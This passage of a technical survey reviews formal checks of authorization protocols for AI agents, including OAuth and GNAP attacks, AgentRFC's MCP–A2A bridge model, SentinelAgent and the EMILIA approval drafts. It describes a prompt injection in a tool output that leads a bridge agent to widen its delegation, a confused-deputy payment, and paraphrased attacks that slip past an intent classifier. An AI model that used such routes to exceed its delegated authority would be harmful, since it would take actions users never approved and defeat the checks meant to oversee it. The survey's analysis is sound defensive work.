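Whether W in particular can obtain "pay" depends on those other conditions. When the only rule is that a holder may pass a permission along certain allowed routes, we can find the answer by searching for a path to W. But policies often have prerequisites, such as allowing an agent to refund a customer only after it checks an account. Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the general question remains undecidable even if nobody ever loses a right, provided that commands can test two cells at once. Attenuation does not help, because a root that holds every permission satisfies it automatically. Agents that can start other agents also provide the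 unlimited creation that the proof needs. A designer who wants a tool that always gives an answer should probably keep prerequisites simple or limit the number of agents.

### An attacker who controls the network

The TLA+ model of revocation contains no signatures. U's delegation is a value of the variable `grant`, and P has no step that could change "none" to "live". In the Alloy model, every arrow in `gives` is genuine. In most models of this kind, nobody can forge, steal or replay a token. A modeller can add an attacker by hand, but then the model contains only the attacks the modeller thought of.

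Tamarin and ProVerif are tools for analysing protocols under attack. Both use a model that goes back to Dolev and Yao in 1983, in which the attacker controls the network. The attacker can read, block, change and replay every message, and build new ones from anything they have learned, but they can't decrypt or sign a message without the key. Because the model treats cryptography as perfect, the tools can find errors in a protocol's logic but not weaknesses in its cryptography.

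In Tamarin, the modeller writes rules that consume some facts and produce others, as Arnaboldi and Tschofenig, in *A Formal Model for Delegated Authorization of IoT Devices Using ACE-OAuth*, explain. A one-time approval might look like this:

```
rule Approve:
  [ Fr(~k) ] --[ Approved(~k) ]-> [ Approval(~k) ]

rule Pay:
  [ Approval(~k) ] --[ Paid(~k) ]-> [ ]
```

`Fr(~k)` creates a fresh value k. The first rule produces an approval and the second consumes it, so each approval allows at most one payment. An exclamation mark, as in `!Approval(~k)`, would make the fact permanent, and Tamarin would find a run with two payments from one approval. The labels in the middle record events for the properties that Tamarin checks.

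According to *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), Tamarin either proves a property for an unlimited number of participants or returns an attack. The paper lists 5G authentication, the TLS 1.3 encryption protocol and the EMV payment card standard among the systems researchers have analysed with it. But Tamarin's search may also run forever, because protocol security is undecidable in general too. ProVerif avoids some of this difficulty by simplifying the protocol. It largely ignores how many times a step happens, so it can report false attacks on protocols that depend on something happening only once, such as those with one-time approvals.

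Computational proofs model cryptography more realistically than Tamarin does, but they usually take more manual work. Messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any efficient program that can make random choices. The proof shows that the attacker has only a negligible chance of success if the underlying cryptography is sound. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for letting agents use secrets, has proofs of this kind. They show how to turn an attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its ingredients, such as the signatures, the encryption or the hash function. The assumptions contribute eight small terms to the bounds on the attacker's advantage.

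### Attacks on OAuth and its relatives

Researchers trying to prove protocols secure have found several attacks on the standards that agent authorization builds on. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016) used a detailed model of the web that included browsers as well as servers. One attack it found is the identity provider mix-up. The attacker runs a login provider and makes a client treat it as the user's choice, although she is logging in with an honest provider. The client then sends her login code to the attacker, who can impersonate her.

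After adding fixes, the researchers proved that OAuth meets their definitions of authorization, authentication and session integrity. Session integrity means, roughly, that an attacker can't log a user in as somebody else or make her use the attacker's resources. The proof covers OAuth with the recommended security practices in place, so it doesn't apply to the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, many of which left out required checks.

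Arnaboldi and Tschofenig analysed ACE-OAuth, a version of OAuth for small devices such as sensors. They first examined one part, the Client Token Protocol, with two older tools, and the standards group removed that part from the specification. They then modelled the whole framework in Tamarin and asked colleagues to design a version for technicians who service factory machines.

The simplest version of that design kept the token and the request secret, but did not provide injective agreement on either. Injective agreement means that both sides agree on a message and that each completed run matches exactly one run on the other side, which rules out replays. The machine's response had neither secrecy nor injective agreement. The researchers then added safeguards one at a time, including a secure channel and signature checks, until the properties held. They also found that one part of the design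 didn't need a replay-protected channel, which would save work on small devices. ACE-OAuth's specification doesn't state its security goals formally, so the researchers had to interpret the text before they could check anything.

Helmschmidt, Hosseyni and colleagues, in *The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol*, analysed GNAP, which OAuth experts designed as a fresh start. They found several attacks while trying to prove it secure. One of them gives an attacker access to an honest user's data:

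1. U asks a client that the attacker runs to fetch her data.
2. The attacker starts the same request at an honest client and receives a link to the authorization server.
3. The attacker passes the link to U, who logs in at the genuine server and approves the request.
4. The honest client receives a token for U's data, but links it to the attacker's session.
5. The attacker reads U's data through the honest client.

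The attack breaks no signature or key, because U approves a real request at the real server. If U uses one browser throughout, the honest client can check that the same browser started and finished the request. Otherwise, the only reliable defence is for U to check which client she is authorizing. The final proof therefore assumes that users check this carefully, which is a demanding assumption for someone who approves requests from several agents a day.

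Another attack gets around the protection of binding a token to a client's key. An attacker who steals such a token can't use it without the key, so the attacker sets up an authorization server, waits for the honest client to request a token from it, and hands over the stolen one. The client presents the token with valid proof that it holds the key, and the attacker gets the data. Using a different key for each authorization server prevents this. A third attack lets the attacker log in as somebody else because a client recognises users by name without checking which server confirmed the name.

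The GNAP working group added Helmschmidt and colleagues' fixes and security guidance to the specification. The researchers wrote their proofs by hand because neither Tamarin nor ProVerif supports their model of the web, which contains complicated nested data such as windows within windows. The four properties they proved concern authorization, authentication and session integrity, so the proofs do not cover what happens when agents delegate further or a user revokes a permission.

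### AITH's five theorems

*AITH* (Chen, 2026) applies Tamarin to a protocol designed for AI agents. The user signs one delegation certificate, and a "boundary engine" then performs six checks on each action without further cryptography. Chen reports that Tamarin verified all five of AITH's security theorems against a Dolev-Yao attacker.

That would be stronger evidence than a bounded search, since Tamarin's proofs cover any number of participants, but its value depends on what the model includes. Much of AITH's protection comes from limits and escalation rules that the boundary engine applies locally, and a model of the messages alone would leave them out. Readers have to request the Tamarin model from the author before they can repeat the check.

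AITH is also claimed to spread a revocation within one second. No theorem about a Dolev-Yao attacker can guarantee that, because the attacker can block every revocation message, so the figure can only apply to a working network. In a simulation of 100,000 operations, 79.5% went ahead automatically, 6.1% went to a person and 14.4% were blocked, but these percentages describe the simulated workload and are little evidence of security. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* lists AITH among the formal foundations for agent security and repeats the Tamarin claim. It also asks what should happen to results that an agent derived from data before someone revoked its access, a question that a proof about messages would not answer.

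### Commit-time authorization in Lean

Lean 4 is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* uses it for commit-time authorization, the rule that a service must check authority in the same step that makes an action permanent. At that moment there must be one complete justification, including a live approval, up-to-date facts and an exact match with the action.

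The word "one" matters. Suppose a user gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket changes to version 8, and the user gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A gate that checks each item separately could combine the live status of approval 3 with the version number from approval 4, and accept a change that no live approval covers. The order of the quantifiers separates the two rules. For a justification J and each required item i, the correct rule is

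∃J ∀i: J supplies a valid i

while the faulty gate checks only

∀i ∃J: J supplies a valid i

The main theorem covers runs of any length. If every protected change passes through the service and each commit is a single step, then every change in the log had a complete and current justification when it took effect. The proof is an induction on events, as in the revocation example, but here Lean checks each inference.

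Of the 139 theorems in the Lean files, 31 correspond to statements in the paper, 88 are supporting lemmas, and 20 are counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. One counterexample is the race between a check and a revocation. The counterexamples are perhaps the most useful part for a designer, because they show which assumptions the result needs.

Another theorem covers an approval service and a resource service on different machines. The approval service issues a reservation that works once and expires. If its lifetime is τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the resource service can use it no later than

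τ + 2ε

after it was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 10.2 seconds. A reservation can outlive the approval behind it, and the Lean files include a run in which it does. The theorem therefore proves single use and a limit on the delay, but not immediate revocation.

The paper states clearly what its proofs leave out. The proofs treat a valid signature as a flag and assume that issuers are honest, policies are complete and nothing can bypass the service. They don't cover crash recovery, policy changes or the cryptographic code, and they don't show that the Python services used in the experiments match the model. The two prototypes that span separate services don't meet all the conditions of the main theorem, because they lack the required guarantees about how approvals are issued.

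*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) relies on written proofs instead. Its framework adds delegation to an organisation's existing access rules, which it represents as a graph of relationships between users, agents and resources. The paper sets out to prove that the addition preserves the existing rules and that agents receive access only as the delegation rules allow. The first property is not obvious, because the rules can include exclusions, such as "every editor except contractors", so adding a relationship can take access away from someone.

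Their argument also relies on the underlying software's requirement that the graph contain no loops. A reader has to check a written proof by hand, and mistakes can survive, as in Zave's proof about Chord. Lean would catch a faulty step, but it would accept the assumption about loops without checking it.

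## What have formal checks of agent protocols found so far?

In 2026, three projects published results from running model checkers on the rules that govern agents' authority. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) modeled five existing protocols with a tool called AgentConform and reported dozens of violations. *SentinelAgent*, a delegation service designed for US government agencies, passed every check. EMILIA, a protocol for approving single high-risk actions, failed three checks during development and now passes them all, according to its company's blog post, *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (EMILIA Protocol, 2026).

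These results don't show that the five existing protocols are less safe than the two new ones. Zheng and Zhang checked other people's specifications against their own principles, while the developers of SentinelAgent and EMILIA each wrote their own design, model and properties.

| | AgentConform | SentinelAgent | EMILIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models describe | Five protocols, and five ways of combining protocols | One service that signs every delegation | The approval of one action |
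| Tools | TLA+ | TLA+ | TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin |
| Bound | 2–3 agents, 2 permissions | Not given in the paper | Not given on the company's pages |
| Properties | 11 principles, 21 composition invariants | 6 | 20 or 26 in TLA+, 15 in Alloy |
| Violations | 33 and 20 | None | None now |
| Who ran the checks | The authors | The author | The company |

### From a specification to 33 violations

Zheng and Zhang studied MCP, A2A and three less familiar protocols. One is ANP, which they call the Agent Negotiation Protocol and which exists as a white paper. The other two share the initials ACP. The Agent Communication Protocol is still evolving. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents and lets an agent read and write files without limiting which ones.

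To translate a protocol into TLA+, Zheng and Zhang collect its text, schemas, diagrams and reference code, and follow the text where these conflict. They extract every clause that affects behaviour and record whether it uses MUST, SHOULD or MAY, the standard words for required, recommended and optional. For MCP, they extracted 37 clauses from eight documents. Each clause becomes a step or a property in the model, and each step belongs to the protocol, the environment (such as a token expiring) or an attacker. TLC then checks each principle in a separate run, because it would otherwise stop at the first violation. They acknowledge that the extraction depends on human judgement.

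The 11 principles include verifiable identity, explicit consent, complete audit records and the revocation of credentials when a session closes. Their version of attenuation, for agents A and B, is

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

where original_caps[A] is the set of A's original permissions. A2A has no rule about the scope of a delegation, so nothing in the protocol stops P, which holds {read}, from delegating {read, pay} to W. TLC needs hardly any searching to find that.

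The invariant also differs from attenuation as defined at the start. If original_caps contains only an agent's initial permissions, as its name suggests, then an agent that receives "pay" from U violates the invariant by passing it on. Zheng and Zhang do describe re-delegating a received permission as an attack, but forbidding it would rule out ordinary chains such as U → P → W. The invariant would also miss a revocation, because original_caps never shrinks.

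### Which violations are only silences?

Zheng and Zhang give each property one of four labels, depending on what the specification contains.

| Label | What the specification contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-mandated | A MUST | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs |
| Spec-recommended | A SHOULD | MCP servers should enforce token expiry |
| Hardening | Nothing on this point | Attenuation in A2A |
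| Completeness | Too little on a whole layer of the protocol | The session lifecycle in ANP |

A violation breaches the standard only if it breaks a mandatory requirement. Of the nine examples that Zheng and Zhang list, two break mandatory requirements, three go against recommendations, and four involve behavior the specification doesn't address. They don't publish this breakdown for all 33 violations, so the total can't be treated as 33 bugs.

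Even the mandated examples fit awkwardly into a check of specifications. A server that obeyed MCP would sanitize its outputs. The fault is in the reference software, which, according to Zheng and Zhang, does no sanitizing at all. (It is also unclear what "sanitize" means for natural language, so a modeller has to choose a meaning.)

A2A leaves scopes to OAuth and to whoever builds the system, perhaps deliberately, but builders sometimes forget to check them. The insurance prototype that Donno and colleagues tested ran over A2A, and its path check never compared one scope with the next. Zheng and Zhang suggest treating such a gap in a protocol as a feature request to its developers, which seems right.

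It is also unclear how many combinations of protocol and principle were checked. Five protocols and 11 principles make 55 combinations, of which 33 would be 60%. But the paper doesn't include the full table, and it describes one protocol as failing "4 of 7 checked" principles. Some combinations may therefore have gone unchecked, so the other 22 aren't necessarily passes. The checks were also limited to two or three agents and two permissions, so a pass doesn't rule out a violation in a larger system, though the violations found still stand.

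Some of the 33 violations could be false alarms. Zheng and Zhang have one category for violations that come from the modeller's own assumptions and another for those that come from ambiguous text, but they don't give totals for either. ANP has the highest proportion of violations that come from ambiguous text.

The results also become outdated quickly. The paper uses the November 2024 version of MCP as its reference, and one of the principles concerns credentials that outlive a session. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so that check would need a new definition to apply to the current protocol.

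AgentConform's second phase turns TLC's counterexamples into tests of real software. One adapter translates seven kinds of step in the MCP model into actual calls, and another does the same for six kinds in the A2A model. Zheng and Zhang report 42 tests on reference software for two protocols. Some tests inject instructions or call tools that a server never declared, while others only search the source code for missing safeguards.

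According to the introduction, these tests confirm the violations in real software. But according to the discussion, the testing is "ongoing", the paper focuses on the method, and confirmed findings will follow once the affected developers know about them. So 42 is the number of tests, and the number of failures has not been published.

### Two protocols with a bridge between them

A system that uses both MCP and A2A needs some program to carry results from one to the other. Zheng and Zhang call this program a bridge and built five TLA+ models of such combinations. The run they stress most goes like this:

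1. A tool's output, which arrives over MCP, contains an instruction that an attacker planted.
2. The bridge takes in the text and comes under the attacker's influence. The model records this by setting a variable to true.
3. The bridge delegates a task over A2A with a wider scope than the original one.
4. Neither protocol's audit trail records what the bridge did.

TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 composition invariants. The exception, which concerns isolation between organisations that delegate to each other, holds by construction. The worst combination, a chain of MCP servers in which one forwards calls to the next, violated all five of its invariants, including one about passing on credentials.

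Zheng and Zhang say that analyzing single protocols could not have detected any of the 20. This is true partly by definition, since the invariants concern a bridge and a model of one protocol has no bridge. Their general principle is that security properties which hold for each protocol alone can fail when the protocols are combined. The run above is a weak example of this because A2A has no attenuation rule, so attenuation already fails without MCP.

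One invariant is hard to express in TLA+. It requires that a gap in one protocol not "correlate" with changes in the other. Establishing a correlation requires comparing several runs, but an invariant concerns a single state, so the model must check something narrower than the invariant's description.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a case in which every check passes but an agent makes a payment it has no authority to make. Suppose agent P has no access to the bank, but agent W does. P asks W over A2A to settle an invoice, and W calls the bank over MCP. Attenuation holds because P hasn't delegated any permission, and the bank accepts the call because W has the permission it uses.

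Security researchers call W a confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into misusing its own authority. One repair is for W's call to carry P's identity as well, so that the gate can allow an action that needs permission p only if

p ∈ scope(P) ∩ scope(W)

The disadvantage is that P can then never ask W for anything P couldn't do itself, and getting such help is often the reason for asking a specialist. A designer who wants specialists has to decide which requests W may serve on its own authority, and no check of MCP or A2A can determine that.

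*SentinelAgent* has a theorem about a different kind of composition, in which two delegation chains run under the same service. If the chains share no data, or only read the same data, both keep their properties, because each property depends only on a chain's own tokens. If one chain can change a record that the other has read, the service must check the affected chain again. Of 50 test scenarios, 45 were safe without this extra check and all 50 were safe with it. The theorem doesn't cover a bridge between two protocols with separate gates.

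*InterSAGE* (2026), a later protocol for communication between agents, includes Zheng and Zhang's composition principle in its threat model. It builds attenuation into the credentials, so attenuation depends less on each implementer following a specification.

### Thirty properties without a model check

Allegrini and colleagues wanted to describe MCP and A2A in a single framework. Their first model is a host agent that receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and assigns them to tools or other agents. The second follows one sub-task from its creation to its completion or failure. They state 16 properties for the first and 14 for the second, including

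AG(Req → AF Resp)

Here A means "in every run", G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula requires that every request eventually gets a response, so it is a liveness property. An example of a safety property is that a financial agent never invests a user's money before another agent has calculated the risk.

*SentinelAgent* credits them with 31 properties, but the April 2026 version of their paper has 30. They stated these properties without checking them. In their conclusion, they leave deriving models from real code and searching those models for violations to future work.

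The list is still useful for planning such a check, although some of the properties need further assumptions. For example, the formula above fails if a tool never answers and the host agent has no time limit. Allegrini and colleagues also name circular delegation as a danger, but they define the host agent's plan as a graph without loops. A checker would find circular delegation only if the model also included the delegations that agents make outside the plan.

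### What did 2.7 million states establish?

In *SentinelAgent*, Patil puts a Delegation Authority Service in charge of every delegation. Agents can't sign their own tokens, and the service checks each request before it signs. Patil defines seven properties and checked six of them in TLA+:

- A delegated scope never exceeds the delegator's scope.
- The security rules attached to a task never disappear along the chain.
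- An auditor can trace every action back to the person who started the chain.
- After the service detects a violation, only a limited number of unauthorized actions can follow.
- An agent can make only the calls on its list.
- An agent can return only permitted types of output.

TLC found no violation in two configurations, one with 368,509 states and one with 2,744,789. The paper doesn't give the number of agents or permissions for either, so it is hard to know what the check covered. Even a small system can have many states. The first revocation model has only one delegation and reaches about 4.4 million states with eleven calls.

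Patil describes the properties as "enforced by construction", meaning that they hold because the service enforces them, provided its code is correct. The comparison in the paper is with a programming language whose safety depends on a correct compiler. The first property shows how little room this leaves for a surprise. A minimal TLA+ version of the signing step might be:

```
Issue(t, s) == /\ t \in tokens
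               /\ s \subseteq t.scope
               /\ tokens' = tokens \cup
                    {[parent |-> t, scope |-> s]}
```

The second line requires the new scope s to be a subset of the parent token t's scope. The invariant to check is that every token's scope is a subset of its parent's. If Issue is the only step that creates tokens, and no step changes them, the invariant only restates the condition.

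The check is still useful because it could catch a second way of creating tokens that lacks the condition, or a revocation that misses some of the tokens further down the chain. It would be more informative if Patil had also removed each condition in turn and shown that TLC then reports a violation. The paper does something similar outside TLA+, with seven attacks that each succeed only when one of the seven properties is missing.

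The limit on unauthorized actions is less clear than the others. Patil writes it as

B ≤ R × h

where h is the interval at which an agent checks for revocation. R is 0 for high-risk tools, h for medium-risk tools and infinite for low-risk tools. For low-risk tools, then, no number of actions could violate the property. For medium-risk tools the formula gives h², but Patil's explanation multiplies the interval by the agent's speed, which makes more sense. An agent that makes five calls a second and checks every ten seconds could make 50 calls. Anyone who repeats the check would need to know which limit the TLA+ model contains.

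Under another of the paper's theorems, an attacker who evades up to six of the seven properties is still restricted in some way. Patil verified this by checking that at least one property remains in each of the 2⁷ − 2 = 126 combinations, but that follows from subtraction alone. The strength of the restriction depends on how much the remaining property prevents. If only traceability is left, an attacker could presumably do anything, though an auditor could find out who did it.

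### The intent check outside the model

The seventh property is that each sub-task serves the user's original purpose. Patil left it out of TLA+ because it depends on a language classifier, which gives the right answer only some of the time.

The service first looks for banned words such as "exfiltrate". The classifier then judges whether the sub-task contradicts the user's request. Even if the classifier finds a contradiction, the service allows the sub-task when its description contains a harmless word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no banned word. This exception reduces false alarms, but an attacker can exploit it. When Patil tested the intent check alone against carefully paraphrased attacks, it detected only 13% of them.

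The full system still detected all 150 attacks in the 516-scenario benchmark and raised no false alarms. The limits on calls and outputs alone achieved the same result, so the benchmark contains no attack that only the intent check could stop. Patil concedes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, a permitted type of output and innocent wording.

Patil also says it is a weakness that the same person designed the benchmark and the defence. A second set of 45 attacks did no better against the defence. Patil says they came from an independent red team but doesn't identify it, and adds that a benchmark designed by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

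The paper also describes the output check in two incompatible ways. In the formal definition, the service blocks every output type that isn't on a permitted list, but in the description of the running protocol, it blocks only the types on a prohibited list. For example, if the permitted types are record data, summaries and counts, and an agent returns an "applicant profile", which is on neither list, the first rule blocks it and the second lets it through.

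The tested code probably uses the permitted list, because it rejected 12 attacks that used alternative names for forbidden outputs. The other wording may be left over from an earlier design. But the paper doesn't specify which rule the TLA+ model contains, and a programmer who built the service from the protocol description would implement the weaker rule.

### An approval that works once, "globally"

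EMILIA covers the approval of one action, such as a bank transfer. An agent proposes the transfer, and the software computes a hash of its exact details. A person uses a key that only they hold to sign an approval containing this hash. The system that makes the transfer marks the approval as used. The resulting receipt lets an auditor verify the approval later without contacting anyone.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, submitted the first version, draft 00, to the Internet Engineering Task Force in June. Draft 11 followed in August. Anybody can submit such a draft, so it carries no endorsement. Both versions require these invariants:

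- An approval reaches a final state at most once.
- A signature counts only for the action it covers.
- No approval leaves a final state.
- Nobody approves their own request, and when a policy needs several approvers, they must all be different.
- An action can be committed only after the full sequence of steps.

Draft 00 promised that an approval would work "at most once, globally", across sessions, operators and time. Suppose a bank has two payment servers, each with its own record of used approvals. An agent presents approval k to both. Neither server has seen it before, so each accepts it once:

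|Accepted₁(k)| = 1 and |Accepted₂(k)| = 1, but |Accepted₁(k) ∪ Accepted₂(k)| = 2

This run can't occur in a model with a single store of used approvals, so TLC could have searched all of that model's states without finding an error, and the claim that the single-use rule holds "globally" would still have been false. This is also a purer composition failure than Zheng and Zhang's bridge, because each server satisfies the single-use rule on its own.

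Schrock corrected the wording in draft 07. In draft 11, an approval works at most once within one shared store, and Schrock adds that the model includes no claim of coordination with other stores. In draft 00, Schrock had also claimed that anyone could confirm offline that a person had approved an action exactly once. Schrock withdrew this claim in the later draft because a receipt can't show whether another server accepted the same approval.

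Another correction came from Arun Thallapelly, who works on a related protocol outside the company. Draft 00 required the software to show the approver a faithful description of the action, but Thallapelly pointed out that nobody can verify this afterwards unless the evidence also records what the software displayed. Draft 10 therefore added an optional record of the display. This record doesn't prove that the approver understood what they signed, or that the screen showed what the software sent to it.

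Draft 11 also closes a gap in approvals by several people. Previously, if a transfer needed two approvers and each signed during a different attempt to get it approved, someone could combine the two signatures and present them as a joint decision. Every signature must now include a random value specific to one attempt, and the verifier rejects any combination of signatures from different attempts.

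### How many properties does EMILIA's model have?

EMILIA Protocol's pages differ on how many TLA+ theorems there are and how to describe them. The blog post gives 26 theorems, 35 Alloy facts and 15 Alloy assertions. The security page gives the same numbers and says the theorems cover both safety and liveness. *Break the ceremony*, which invites people to attack the protocol, calls all 26 "invariants" and names six. *Trust before high-risk action*, a page for investors, gives 20 theorems and describes them as "machine-verified, 0 errors".

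If some of the 26 are liveness properties, they can't all be invariants. The counts of 20 and 26 might differ because the investors' page is older, or because the TLA+ file declares 26 theorems and TLC checks only 20 of them. The second explanation would matter more, because TLC would never have tested the other six. A reader would need TLC's configuration and output to settle the number.

The 35 Alloy facts deserve more attention than the 15 assertions, because Alloy assumes the facts without checking them. Three assertions failed during development. According to the blog post, these failures exposed real gaps in the protocol, and the developers fixed them by adding facts that now keep the assertions true. This is a good result if the software enforces each new fact, but otherwise the facts only exclude the counterexamples from the model, as `NoLoops` did.

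In the blog post's example, the company uses TLA+ to check that nobody can use a signature for one request to complete another. In Alloy, it declares as a fact the matching rule that each completed request has exactly one signature of its own, which means the rule is assumed rather than checked. Alloy therefore can't catch an error in that rule, although the post presents the two tools as complementary ways of catching errors.

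The company's description of the protocol also differs from the drafts. In EMILIA Protocol's *Trust, enforced at the action level*, the final state of a successful request is "executed", meaning the action is complete. In the drafts it is "committed", and Schrock stresses that a receipt doesn't prove that anything happened. If the bank's server crashes after marking an approval as used but before sending the money, the request has been committed but not executed.

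### What EMILIA's models leave out

Both drafts have a section on the limits of the formal models. According to Schrock, the TLA+ and Alloy models show that, within the modelled system, nobody can reuse an approval, approve their own request, bypass the sequence or commit an action halfway. They prove nothing about how a language model behaves or about a server that an attacker has taken over.

In draft 11, the models still leave out the link between the approver's device and the approval it signs, the log of receipts, and the directory that records which key belongs to which person. The directory is an important omission because, if EMILIA's operator controls it, the operator could register its own key under an approver's name, and every signature from that key would pass. The rule against self-approval would still hold in the model, because the two names differ. For the same reason, it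 would hold if one person had registered under two names.

The protection also depends on where the company's customer installs the gate. In the strongest arrangement, the bank's own payment system verifies the approval. In a weaker one, a separate program verifies it, and anyone who controls that program's code can bypass the check. In the weakest, the software only produces records, and actions go ahead regardless. Schrock says that mistaking a proof about the protocol for a guarantee about such an installation is "the most common overclaim in this category".

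*Break the ceremony* lists, among its machine-checked guarantees, that a delegated agent can never exceed its principal's authority. But Draft 11 lists the check for this rule as one of three mechanisms that the reference software doesn't yet exercise. So the company advertises a property of the model that its published software may not enforce.

The newer models are more informative. Draft 00 had no model of approvals by several people, but an Alloy model now covers them. Schrock also describes a Tamarin model that combines signatures, two approvals, revocation and single use, in which Tamarin verified ten properties. The developers then removed two safeguards separately. Without the step that marks an approval as used, Tamarin found a run that used one receipt twice. Without the requirement to consult an exact version of the authority records, it found a run that relied on an outdated version.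 These failures show that the model can represent the attacks and that both safeguards are necessary. The model treats signatures as perfect, though, and Schrock notes that a separate Tamarin model of joint approval covers only the case where two out of two approvers must agree, so it proves nothing about three out of five.

### Who else has checked?

EMILIA's company reruns TLC and Alloy whenever a developer changes the code, and the standard run takes less than five minutes. This guards against accidental changes to the model, but it repeats the same search each time. Patil released the SentinelAgent specification and benchmark as open source, so others can rerun them. Moltbot's *formal verification*, which documents TLA+ models of an agent framework, includes the commands for running TLC and a warning that the models and the code may come to differ.

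EMILIA is the only one of the three projects with an outside result, which concerns its software rather than the formal models. Schrock reports that a separately written receipt verifier in Rust passed 164 test cases in July, but this result doesn't cover tests added since then. The company's own verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree with each other. Schrock counts them as a consistency check rather than as independent implementations because they all come from the same repository. Draft 11 added a procedure for verifying an approval before an action, which has one verifier and 27 test cases, all from the company.

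*Break the ceremony* reports no confirmed breaks, by the company's own count. This is weak evidence of security, because the page doesn't say how many people have tried, and the isolated test system for attackers wasn't open yet. The company also wants a security firm to review the cryptographic protocol, but was still waiting for a pilot customer to fund the review.

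## Why does a checked model leave the code unproven?

TLC, Alloy and Tamarin check a description of the program that approves the payments, not the program itself. A programmer writes the program separately, usually in another language. A result about the description applies to the program only if the program behaves as described, and that needs its own proof.

### What refinement requires

The relation to prove is refinement, in which every step of the code matches a step that the model permits, or no step at all. To make this precise, let f be a function that turns each state of the code into a state of the model and drops details such as log files. The code refines the model if two conditions hold for every state s that the code can reach:

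- If s is a starting state of the code, then f(s) satisfies Init.
- If the code can go from s to s′, then either Next permits the step from f(s) to f(s′), or f(s) = f(s′).

By induction, every run of the code then corresponds to a run of the model, so any invariant of the model holds of f(s) for every state s that the code reaches. The case f(s) = f(s′) covers steps of the code that the model omits, such as writing a log entry.

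The mapping f has to preserve whatever matters outside the program. In the payment model, a call must be "done" in f(s) exactly when the bank has sent the money. If f instead sent every state of the code to the model's starting state, any program would pass. As with safety properties in general, a program that never does anything also meets both conditions.

### One Revoke step on three machines

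The TLA+ model that combines checking the permission and paying in a single step, Pay, also has a single step, Revoke, that changes `grant` from "live" to "revoked". In the code, the authorization server might keep the permission in a database, while gate A has a cached copy that expires after a minute and gate B, on another server, updates its copy when a message arrives. Revoking would then take three changes, and payments could happen between them.

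The obvious mapping fails if it counts the permission as revoked at the database write, because Gate A can still pay from its old copy. That payment matches no step in the model, where Pay requires a live grant.

A mapping that works counts the permission as revoked only when all three copies are:

f(grant) = "revoked" if database = copy A = copy B = "revoked", and "live" otherwise

The last gate to change then performs the model's Revoke step, and the earlier changes match no step. For the proof to go through, somebody has to establish each of the following:

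| Step in the code | Step in the model | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| The server writes "revoked" to the database | None | The write survives a crash, and nothing later restores "live" |
| Gate A's copy expires and it reads the database | Revoke if gate B has already changed, otherwise none | The gate reads the current record and not an out-of-date replica |
| Gate B receives the message | Revoke if gate A has already changed, otherwise none | The gate stores the change permanently |
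| Either gate makes a payment | Pay | Reading the copy and paying are one indivisible step |
| A machine restarts | None | No copy goes from "revoked" back to "live" |

Even a complete proof rules out only payments made after the last gate has changed, which is roughly stage C4 in Liu, Yu and Zhang's list.

Revoking P's permission may also have to cancel tokens that other agents obtained through it. A model can do that in one line because it records where W's authority came from, but the code may have no such record. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another doesn't require any lasting link between them. Vault, a program for managing secrets, keeps such links and normally revokes a token's children with it, although it allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent.

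### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Proofs about running code do exist, but bugs have been found in projects that have them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, even though machine-checked proofs covered the systems' implementations. None of the agent protocols in the previous section has such a proof.

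Of the 16 bugs, 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in the specifications and three were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, specifically including protocol bugs.

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. A gate's crash is harmless only if the tools behind it refuse every call while it is down. One crash began in verified code. A Verdi function that lists the entries missing from another server's log ran out of stack memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use. A gate that checks delegation chains recursively could fail the same way on a very long chain.

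The most alarming tool bug made IronFleet's build program accept any program, even one that asserted "false". The build program read the verifier's report of zero errors and stopped before the next line, which showed that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The software that reports a successful build therefore needs testing too.

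### Crashes, caches and clocks

Verdi's recovery code shows how a restart can undo a revocation. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another bug, a recovering server that couldn't open the snapshot because of a temporary error treated it as missing, then answered requests as if the earlier operations had never happened. A gate that stored its revocations this way would accept P's payments again after a restart. The mapped state would go from "revoked" to "live", and the model has no such step.

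The authorized action can also take several steps. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with a provider. The controller then gets a successful reply to its cancel request, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a booking. A model with a single Book step would not contain this run.

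Caches and clocks can lengthen a delay that the designers accepted. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses tokens that expire after about five minutes, but a revoked agent may keep its access for longer. Suppose U revokes P's permission just after P gets a new token. The bank's gate caches a successful check for 60 seconds without rechecking the expiry time, and its clock is 30 seconds slow. P can then keep paying for up to six and a half minutes. If P can also renew its token at a server that hasn't received the revocation, it gets another five minutes. A model with one perfect clock and no caches has none of these extra delays.

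### Tokens as text

A model represents a delegation as a triple such as (P, W, {read}), which any two programs read the same way. In code, the delegation is a string of characters that each program has to interpret, and two programs may interpret it differently.

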